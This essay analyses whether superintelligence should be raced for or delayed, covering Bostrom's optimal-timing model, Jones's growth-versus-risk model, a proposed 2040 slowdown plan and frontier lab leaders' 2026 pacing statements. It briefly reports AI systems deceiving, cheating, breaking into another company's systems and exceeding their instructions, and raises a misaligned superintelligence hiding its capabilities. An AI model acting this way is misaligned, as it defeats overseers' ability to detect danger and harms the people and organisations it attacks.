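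Aschenbrenner fears that a chief executive who controlled superintelligence could overthrow the government without even his employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. He would rather rely on the American system of courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, which has lasted for centuries. He says the arrangements that AI labs made to restrain themselves collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He probably means OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back within days.

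But his worry about chief executives applies to presidents too. According to the work on AI-enabled coups, generals can't stop a leader whose army no longer needs them, and a single project would put all the most capable AI in one place for a plotter to take. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher, who also wants the United States to beat China, argues that automating the army and the executive branch without stronger checks could permanently take away Americans' freedom.

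Several companies might restrain each other, since a plotter at one of them would face rivals with AI almost as good. An intelligence explosion might remove this protection by letting one company pull far ahead. People who expect a very fast explosion therefore have some reason to prefer a government project with good oversight to a private winner with none, while those who expect the leading companies to stay close together have a better case for keeping them separate. Aschenbrenner does suggest some oversight of the government project, with the Senate confirming its senior officials. He notes that even the vice president didn't know about the bomb during the original Manhattan Project.

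### What decides between racing and restraint?

The acceleration claim can support arguments for or against an AI race. Aschenbrenner uses it to argue for winning one, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use it to argue that nobody should try to win. It can also support a treaty, because two countries that both expect a century of new weapons within a decade share a strong interest in slowing down.

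Aschenbrenner calls hopes for such a treaty "fanciful". He contrasts it with 1980s arms control, which worked because each side kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither would have gained anything by secretly building a few more. With superintelligence, a country that cheated for a few months might win outright. This is a good objection if cheating is hard to detect, but training the largest models takes enormous data centres, which are difficult to hide. He expects the biggest to use 100 gigawatts. Inspectors would have a harder time if better software made it possible to train such models in small data centres.

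An example with invented numbers shows how much the conclusion depends on the added premises. Suppose a country has a 60 percent chance of winning a race, but haste brings a 40 percent risk of producing AI that nobody controls. Its chance of winning and keeping control is 36 percent. Now suppose a treaty would cut the risk of losing control to 10 percent and give each side half of the benefits. If half the benefits are worth half as much as all of them, the treaty is worth 45 percent of the full benefits, compared with 36 percent for racing. If there is also a 25 percent chance that the other side cheats and takes everything, the treaty's value falls to about 34 percent, slightly less than racing. And if haste carried only a 10 percent risk of losing control, racing would be worth 54 percent, more than the treaty even if nobody cheated.

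So the choice depends mainly on how likely misalignment is and how well countries can check on each other. How much a race could achieve depends on whether rivals can sabotage a project in time. People who agree about how fast science will advance can still disagree about all three.

Critics who reject the speed claim think much of this argument is premature, though their objection applies only to Aschenbrenner's dates. One critic, writing for Lawfare, points out that a delay of even ten years would change what governments should do. The critic cites an older survey in which AI researchers did not expect a 50 percent chance of automating work such as AI research until 2060, but admits that the respondents may not have been typical. If AGI is decades away, a crash programme now would provoke China long before there was anything to win, and governments would have time to improve security and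 negotiate.

Another objection doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts superintelligence, which might make a narrow lead decisive, with AI that is "bounded and jagged", which reaches limits and is much better at some tasks than others. If AI is bounded and jagged, a country could be a year ahead in AI and still lose a war because its rival had more ships. Spending on factories, allies and the wider use of AI would then make more sense than spending everything on reaching AGI first.

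### US policy by October 2026

The United States had not started anything like The Project by early October 2026. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, published that May, Dubach compared the essay's predictions with events. Most of the technical predictions he examined had come true or were on course, unlike most of the political ones. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the government had loosened its export controls. Dubach treats these results as provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later. Aschenbrenner also expected the government to act late and suddenly, as it did over Covid in March 2020.

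The government became more involved that autumn. The Associated Press reported that in September President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed an accord under which the companies would police themselves. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and leaves the companies separate and in charge of their own models, so it is much closer to light regulation than to a Manhattan Project. Gizmodo reported in October that Trump had picked Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The choice fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that national security officials would take over the subject, but it doesn't give the government control of any AI company.

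After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States also announced regular talks with China on superintelligence and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios, with the next exchange due by November. Neither limits what either country can build. The channel could still be useful if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about sabotage, because a government whose data centre suddenly failed could use it to ask what happened before deciding that the other side had attacked.

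## What does delay cost if advanced AI would soon cure most diseases?

A treaty that slowed AI would also postpone any cures that AI could find. Someone who expects AI to bring a century of new weapons within a decade has similar reasons to expect a century of new medicine, as Amodei does. Anyone who uses the acceleration claim to argue for slowing AI therefore also has to count the lives and wellbeing lost because a beneficial technology arrives later than it could have.

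Nick Bostrom has approached this question from two moral starting points, more than twenty years apart, and reached nearly opposite answers.

### Why future people favour waiting

"Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper by Bostrom, argues that safety matters far more than speed in developing technology, even though so many people could live if humanity settled other galaxies that a short delay would prevent a huge number of possible lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose at most about 1 percent of what humanity could achieve, while extinction would lose all of it. By Bostrom's estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

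If cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a ten-million-year delay, then by the same reasoning a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. The deaths of people waiting for a cure would hardly affect the result, because future people would far outnumber them.

This argument gives full weight to people who may never exist. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist regardless of our choice. On that view, extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, but the generations who would never be born don't add to the loss.

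### The 97 percent limit

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a person-affecting view, counting only effects on people now alive, and leaves future generations for later work. Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of disease. His reason is that 170,000 people die every day and, without some great change in medicine, everyone now alive will die too.

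He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

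(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The limit is about 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people already have.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that people would live 1,400 more years. If superintelligence gave them only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the limit would fall to 33 percent, since a two-thirds chance of 60 years gives an expected 40 years. Bostrom also allows for life getting better. If those 60 years were twice as good as life now, the limit would rise to 67 percent.

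### What if the cures come late?

Bostrom's rule assumes that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives. If developing and testing the cures instead took 30 years after the launch, and people kept dying at the present rate (one in 40 each year in Bostrom's model), more than half of those alive at the launch would die before the cures were ready. But the survivors would gain so many years that the limit would fall only to 94 percent.

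It matters more whether people would get the cures without superintelligence. DaystarEld, a commenter on the paper, complains that Bostrom models the rate of safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance of life extension from ordinary biotechnology. The table applies Bostrom's death rates to some invented dates:

| Cures if superintelligence is launched now | Cures without superintelligence | Highest risk worth taking |
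|---|---|---|
| At once | Never | 97% |
| After 30 years | Never | 94% |
| At once | After 50 years | 69% |
| After 30 years | After 50 years | 37% |

Slow medical progress alone weakens the argument only slightly, as does another route to the same cures if superintelligence would deliver them at once. Together they reduce the limit on acceptable risk by more than half. If both routes took 50 years, launching superintelligence would not lengthen anyone's life, and no risk would be worth taking for that purpose.

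Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could push back the best launch date considerably. He thinks AI just short of AGI is unlikely to produce one quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach people around the world. These delays are a good reason for doubt, but they apply to cures from superintelligence too, and his main calculations leave them out.

Some critics also asked why the paper leaves out cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom replied that current methods might already preserve people well enough, but that hardly anyone uses them.

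### How long should people wait?

In reality, the choice isn't only between now and never. Safety researchers could make a launch less dangerous if they had more time, but people would die while they worked. Bostrom models this with a risk that shrinks each year:

risk at time t = p₀ × e^(−rt)

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r measures how fast safety work reduces it. His formula for the best launch date amounts to a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to:

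(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

In this expression, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, r is about 0.105 and, under the rule, the launch should happen when the risk falls to 19 percent. At that point, another year of work would cut the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so the harm from waiting would roughly equal the benefit.

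If launching today carried a 50 percent risk, the rule would give these results:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | About 9 years | 32% |
| 10% | About 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | About 4 years | 3% |

People wait longest when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting gains them too little to be worthwhile, and if it is very fast, they soon have most of the benefit and little reason to keep waiting.

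However, the model's death rate of 1 in 40 a year is too high for a short wait. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year among the world's 8 billion people, while the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the population. People can still have 40 years left on average because most of them are far from death. In the example where safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, a death rate of 0.8 percent would lower the launch limit from 19 percent to about 6 percent. The limit would rise again as today's population aged, but the best wait would still be longer than nine years.

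### What discounting does

So far, a year of life in the year 3000 has counted as much as a year of life now. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3 percent, which makes a year of life worth about 3 percent less for each year further in the future it falls. An expected 1,400 years of life is then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. In the choice between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

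Discounting also makes it better to wait longer if superintelligence only lengthens life. If it also makes life much better, discounting can make it better to launch sooner, because an impatient person doesn't want to put off the better life. For example, when safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year and life after launch is twice as good, a 3 percent discount rate raises the launch limit from 19 to 25 percent.

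*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that the risk of extinction itself leads people to discount the future, which weakens their incentive to prevent extinction.

Bostrom then adjusts for people valuing extra years less when they already expect a long life. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. This adjustment lengthens the best waits, though not drastically with the value he takes from health economics.

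### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The best time to pause depends on when safety work is most productive. Bostrom expects moderate progress until AGI exists, because researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they can study AGI itself, he expects a few weeks or months of very fast progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, and then a slowdown as they run out of easier problems.

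If he is right, a pause is most valuable just after developers have built AGI and before they deploy it widely. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, people should speed up AGI development to reach that productive period sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Researchers could also use the pause to test the system. In another version of the model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20 percent risk would pass four times out of five, so one pass would be weak evidence that it is safe. Repeated tests could still identify the most dangerous systems, and the best policy is to launch early after good results and late after bad ones. Bostrom says this works only if the people in charge are willing to wait when the results are bad.

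Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. One that came too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. A ban that exempted the military could move AI work into secret projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might leap ahead once the pause ended. He is least worried about a leading developer pausing to use its lead for safety work, but he notes that current leads are only a few months.

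The advice depends on the claim that safety work goes fastest once AGI exists. Nobody has tested this, and Yudkowsky and Soares would doubt that people could safely study such a system. A company might also find it hard to stop when it has a finished product and competitors are close behind.

### Growth or survival?

Economists have asked a similar question about wealth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for much faster growth. In his main model, consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year without AI, and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year, but there is a one-off chance, δ, that everyone dies when people start using it. A planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing uses the AI if:

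U(without AI) < (1 − δ) × U(with AI)

U is total wellbeing over time, with the future discounted. The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. It also depends on whether AI saves lives:

| γ | Highest risk worth taking for faster growth | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
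| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of each additional unit to a quarter of what it was. More wealth therefore soon justifies little extra danger, and even infinite consumption would raise the limit on acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent. Longer lives don't lose their value this way. Jones explains that extinction risk and lower mortality are "in the same units", since both change a person's chance of being alive.

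The limit in Jones's model also depends on the speed of medical progress. If γ is 2 and the death rate halves only 30 years after people start using AI, the limit is about 20 percent instead of 29. His limits are far below Bostrom's 97 percent partly because he discounts the future and assumes that life expectancy only doubles, from 100 to 200 years.

Jones finds that caring more about the distant future can raise the limit, which seems to contradict "Astronomical Waste". If AI brings infinite wealth but no medical benefit, caring more about the distant future lowers the limit from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when γ is 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, it raises the limit from about 30 to 91 percent, because future generations would live longer too and, with an unchanged birth rate, their numbers would keep growing.

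The two results conflict less than they seem to. Jones compares a world that uses AI with one that never halves its death rate. "Astronomical Waste" compares getting technology now with getting it later. If people could have the same cures a few decades later with less risk, Jones's result would give someone who cared about the distant future no reason to hurry.

Jones says it may be best to delay AI while people make it safer, but his model doesn't include that option. Tom Houlden's *Extension for EAs* (2024) adds it, and a later correction to the paper shows that a pause is best for some values.

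### Would people agree to the operation?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, which a surgeon needs from the patient. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree to superintelligence, but not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey to support this guess, and Bostrom has none either.

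Consent matters partly because, as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes, a few individuals with exceptionally little fear of risk might make the decision for everyone. People also have different interests. Bostrom accepts that an early launch is better for someone old, sick or poor than for someone young and comfortable. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours launching sooner. That is reasonable if the cures reach them, but even Amodei doubts that all the health benefits would reach the poorest countries within a decade.

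Häggström's other main objection is that many people alive today care about what happens after they die. Bostrom suggests that people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, because grandparents might wait for their grandchildren's sake while younger people might hurry for their parents'. But Häggström points out that this covers only living people. Someone who wants humanity to continue loses something extra if it goes extinct, even on a view that counts only existing people, as long as that view respects their preferences.

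A little concern for future generations changes the best launch date considerably. In the example where launching today carries a 50 percent risk and safety work removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best date for people who care only about their own lifespans is about nine years away, when the risk is 32 percent. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, they could wait about 22 years, which would lower the risk to 16 percent. Waiting 50 years would lower it to 4 percent, but would also reduce the life expectancy of people alive today from 774 years to 414.

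Häggström accuses Bostrom of giving himself a way out, because he can disown any reckless conclusion as merely what the person-affecting view implies. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that he doesn't endorse that view all things considered, but thinks it could be part of a better one and is worth working out separately. Philosophers often examine views this way, and the paper says its analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. But "swift to harbor, slow to berth" is practical advice, and policymakers may remember it without the moral assumption behind it.

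The model also treats death as the worst outcome. Several commenters feared that superintelligence controlled by a few people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude. Someone who thinks this is a serious possibility should accept less risk than the formulas suggest.

### The dispute over footnote 21

In footnote 21, Bostrom explains that the risk in his formulas can also mean the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. One commenter used this to describe a deal in which a launch is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent another 1,400 years each. In the simple model, this is exactly as good as Bostrom's gamble, which has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the deal monstrous. The commenter argued that the gamble is worse still for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the 3 percent who survive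 the deal could have children and rebuild.

Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. His later models account for other things that matter. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that the commenter's deal would leave some people with vastly longer lives than others.

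Bostrom is right about what the simple model shows. But the commenter answered that the same comparison is also an objection to the later models, in which launching is sometimes the best choice even at a high risk, such as the 32 percent in the example above. The paper's abstract also says that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting", so readers have some excuse for taking the numbers as advice. Jones admits that his own model has the same weakness, because it treats the death of 10 percent of people as equal to a 10 percent chance of extinction. He notes that many people would disagree and that their view could justify more caution.

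### Cures before superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks people could have most of the benefits during a delay. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how governments could postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look*, the group wants the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown, with AI companies sharing almost everything about their systems except the models themselves.

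Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the plan, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two countries would control the supply of new AI chips, find an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. They would let AI improve until the mid-2030s and then stop at roughly the level of the best human minds. Under heavy guard, these systems would work on AI safety and other problems, including disease. Alexander imagines cures for cancer in 2035.

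Kokotajlo's plan would hardly feel like a slowdown. He told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the economy would still roughly double every year under the plan.

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in ten years. The plan's delay would cause all of those deaths only if superintelligence could end death immediately in 2030 and nothing else could reduce deaths before 2040. Amodei's compressed century requires a "country of geniuses", which is close to what the plan allows in the mid-2030s. Anyone who accepts his forecast should therefore expect much of the medical progress to come without superintelligence.

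2035 still seems too early for cancer cures, given how long drug trials usually take. But drugs designed by a superintelligence in 2030 would also need trials, unless it could predict their effects so well that regulators no longer required trials. If trials are the main bottleneck, the delay in reaching patients would be closer to the gap between the first genius-level AI and the first superintelligence than to the full ten years.

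The plan and Bostrom's advice both involve pausing once very capable AI is available, and they differ mainly over how long the pause should last. Bostrom finds that even if death rates collapsed before the launch, the best pause would often be only somewhat longer, because he expects safety work to slow down after the first year or so and uses a discount rate of 3 percent. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent and a high starting risk, the best pause in his model is much longer. The case for a ten-year pause is therefore strongest if researchers would keep making AI safer for most of that time.

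Both also depend on people controlling the AI they have during the pause. Alexander admits that the planned controls wouldn't hold a true superintelligence. He also worries about going too slowly, since the treaty could collapse, a country could use hidden chips, or better technology could let small groups train dangerous AI.

### Could delay make extinction more likely?

In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The costs of caution*, one commenter agreed that people should slow all AI if the only alternative was to slow none, but thought they could slow dangerous AI without holding back medicine. The commenter also acknowledged that the general-purpose systems people might want to slow could be the ones that automate medical research. The 2040 plan tries to solve this problem by limiting how capable those systems become while letting researchers use them.

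Others in the effective altruism movement reject the longtermist argument for delay, which relies on the enormous number of people who could live in the future. They think it gives almost no weight to the billions of people alive today because of speculation about what might happen in millions of years. The deaths caused by delay are also much easier to predict than the effect of delay on the distant future.

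Uncertainty about the size of that effect does little to weaken the longtermist argument, because a ten-year delay needs to reduce extinction risk by only a millionth of a percentage point. It is more damaging to the argument if we don't know whether delay would reduce the risk or increase it. A pause could make extinction more likely if it moved AI into secret military projects or led to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended, and then the huge number of future people would count against delay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model gives another reason for doubt, since halting progress also prolongs exposure to existing dangers.

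The longtermist argument also assumes that a future without people would be almost worthless. But an AI that replaced humanity might settle the galaxies itself, and its existence could have some value if it were conscious and lived well. Bostrom leaves the moral status of digital minds out of his 2026 paper. Someone who thinks AI successors would probably have good lives would see less reason to delay for the sake of the distant future, though the people those AIs replaced would lose just as much.

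## What changes when company leaders issue the warnings?

By November 2026, some of the people asking for a delay ran the companies that would have to carry it out. Amodei, who made the most detailed case for a delay, had called a substantial slowdown untenable in January. By the end of November he was postponing the training of his company's next model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) traces his hopes and fears about AI to the same belief. He writes that he began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. He soon concluded that a technology able to do the reasoning needed to find a cure could also do the reasoning needed to cause great harm. Someone who didn't expect AI to transform medicine would have less reason to fear what else it could do.

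Amodei also thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. A careful company could show that safety attracts recruits and customers, and its rivals would then copy it. He calls this a "Race to the Top" but admits that it works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

### The country of geniuses as a threat

In January 2026, Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, turned the "country of geniuses" from his earlier essay into a security problem. He asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. They can take ten mental steps for every one that anyone else takes. He thinks a national security adviser should then ask five questions:

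1. Does the country have hostile goals, and could it defeat everyone else?
2. If its people obey orders like mercenaries, could terrorists use some of them?
3. If a dictator or a company controls it, could that owner dominate the world?
4. If it only trades peacefully, could it still cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth?
5. Could all the new technology it produces destabilise the world?

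Only the last question is directly about scientific compression, and the other four would remain without it.

Amodei worries most about biology, because a biological attack could kill so many people and is so hard to defend against. He answers the objection that AI geniuses in a data centre have no bodies by saying they could take over self-driving cars, build robots or pay people to act for them. He also expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

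He still favoured building powerful AI. In the January essay he argued that the recipe is so simple that somebody will follow it. If companies in democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. He preferred to keep advanced chips from China. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that China is several years behind in making such chips in quantity, and that the critical period probably falls within those years.

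But chips could also make a slowdown possible. Suppose a treaty froze the size of training runs but didn't restrict algorithms. At the growth rates MacAskill and Moorhouse use for both, a dangerous system that would otherwise have been five years away would be about 12 years away. Automated research or hidden data centres could shorten that time, but even an agreement with large gaps might add several years.

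### Häggström's objections

In the post where he criticises Bostrom's case for an early launch, Häggström credits Amodei for speaking so openly about risk, but objects to how he treats people who are more worried. In his January essay, Amodei complains that "doomers" use language that recalls religion or science fiction. Häggström asks how anyone could discuss a plan to build a country of geniuses in a datacenter without sounding like science fiction.

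Häggström also accuses Amodei of appealing to authority. Amodei writes that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat theories about its behaviour turn out wrong. Häggström replies that if Amodei's lab work has shown him why a superintelligence wouldn't seek power, he should explain the reasoning.

Häggström is right that experience with today's models can't settle how a much more capable one would behave. But Amodei does expect AI to pick up many strange behaviours in training, and thinks some of them could be persistent and destructive even if AI has no general tendency to seek power. He and Häggström mainly disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

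Amodei said on a podcast that if a country of geniuses existed in a datacenter, "we would know it". Häggström also objects to this, because a misaligned superintelligence might hide how capable it was. This possibility is a serious problem for any plan that relies on people noticing when to stop.

Häggström's harshest criticism is of Amodei himself. He reads the essay's rousing final paragraph as the work of a man who sees himself as humanity's hero and might launch superintelligence without asking anyone. He suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does, though nobody can establish that from an essay. Häggström also feared that Amodei would press ahead at full speed, but by September Amodei was asking the industry to slow down, though his company was still building AI.

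### What the staff asked for

Amodei moved towards that position in stages. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about crowded crises depends on the same difference in speed between AI progress and political institutions.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that gathered more than 1,200 signatures. The companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and the statement warns of "a real risk" that this will speed up AI capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, though it says the size of the speed-up is hard to predict. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the signatories ask the US government to support an international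 effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is why so many people could sign, since they didn't have to agree on whether it was time to slow down or how bad the outcome might be.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination* lists Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, among the signatories. Comments from other signatories show that signing commits them to little. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis.

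OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment, although its chief AI scientist had signed. Altman said in an interview that the industry might have to pace AI development so society had time to "harden" itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had recently proposed an international body to set standards for new models.

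### "We must slow the pace"

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for an actual slowdown. Before giving the warning, Amodei repeats his promise of medical progress but changes when the 5 to 10 years begin. In 2024, he counted them from the arrival of powerful AI. Now he believes AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", which turns a conditional claim into a forecast for 2031 to 2036. Approval usually takes eight years from the first human study, so a cure would have to enter trials by 2028 to meet even the later date.

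He gives two reasons for slowing down. One is the Hugging Face incident. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than the agents in that incident, could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The other reason is that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports some outside support for this from November, when METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to AI. This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own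 figures on how much work its models lead. But a doubling is far short of a tenfold speed-up, and the estimate covers the kind of task that suits AI best.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom similarly predicts that safety work will go fastest once researchers can study AGI itself, but Amodei expects the productive period to begin earlier, with systems that already exist.

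He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators would have desks, passes and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. The company could remove sensitive details but not findings that were merely unfavourable. The second step would probably need the US government to exempt the companies from competition law so that they could negotiate. For the third, Amodei suggests a speed limit on AI that improves itself, similar to the treaty limits on American and Soviet missiles, and calls it just about possible.

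Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) compares the Anthropic CEO's essay with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said the industry was gambling with people's lives, and finds the same diagnosis in both. But Anthropic's only unilateral promise was to let others monitor it, which doesn't slow AI development.

Leaders of the other companies responded favorably. Altman agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed all of Amodei's plan. The governments whose help the plan's later steps require were hostile. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports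 that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* saw an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that the plan includes tighter limits on China's access to chips, which gave China some grounds for suspicion.

### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment. He called six weeks substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is only about a ninth of a year, the shorter of the two periods he had said could greatly reduce the risk.

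Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* describes Amodei's other measures, which he presents as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others will follow. He also wants a law that would let regulators block dangerous models and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Safety work would be exempt.

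The waiting period would directly limit the speed of an intelligence explosion. With a 90-day wait, a company could use at most about four new generations a year to build their successors, however fast the AI worked. In *AI 2027*, the three steps to superintelligence take nine months, and a 90-day wait at each step would roughly double that. Anthropic has adopted a much weaker version, a 14-day wait, which would allow about 26 generations a year.

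*Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the documents for its sale of shares in October, saying it needed to protect the model from theft. Meanwhile, it released new products in September and on 9 November. The newsletter accepts that the delay is probably real, since a company can face legal action for lying to investors in such documents.

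Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, eleven days after they began trading. The rise shows that the delay didn't frighten investors, but it is weak evidence of Amodei's motives. A major stock index was adding the company at the end of that day, so many funds had to buy its shares whatever he wrote.

### Do they mean it?

Actions that cost a company something are better evidence of sincerity than essays. The difficulty is that a company with no fear of catastrophe could have had its own reasons for each of these steps:

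| Step | What it gave up | An ordinary reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Early sales of a new model | Customers don't want AI that exceeds its instructions |
| Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | Misuse could have damaged the company |
| Anthropic postponed training by six weeks | Part of a short lead | A thief could copy a badly guarded model |
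| Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit evaluators | Some secrecy | Outside checks reassure customers and regulators |

OpenAI's decision is a good example. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* reports that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that OpenAI needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Its leaders may have feared a disaster, and they may also have wanted to avoid selling a faulty product two months after their models had broken into another company.

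Holding back Mythos for four months is the strongest evidence in the table, because that is a long time in this industry. But Amodei described this sacrifice himself, only months afterwards. He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The pledge makes greed a weaker explanation but doesn't count against Häggström's suspicion about ambition.

Promises are also getting harder to keep as they become more specific. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the full access an employee would have, because both have trade secrets to protect. The companies may still have made their promises sincerely in September and only later discovered what keeping them would require.

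The warnings could be completely sincere and still be wrong. The staff who signed the July statement can see models that the public can't, so their opinion deserves some weight. But people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to take a job at an AI company, and colleagues influence each other. A thousand signatures are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements would be.

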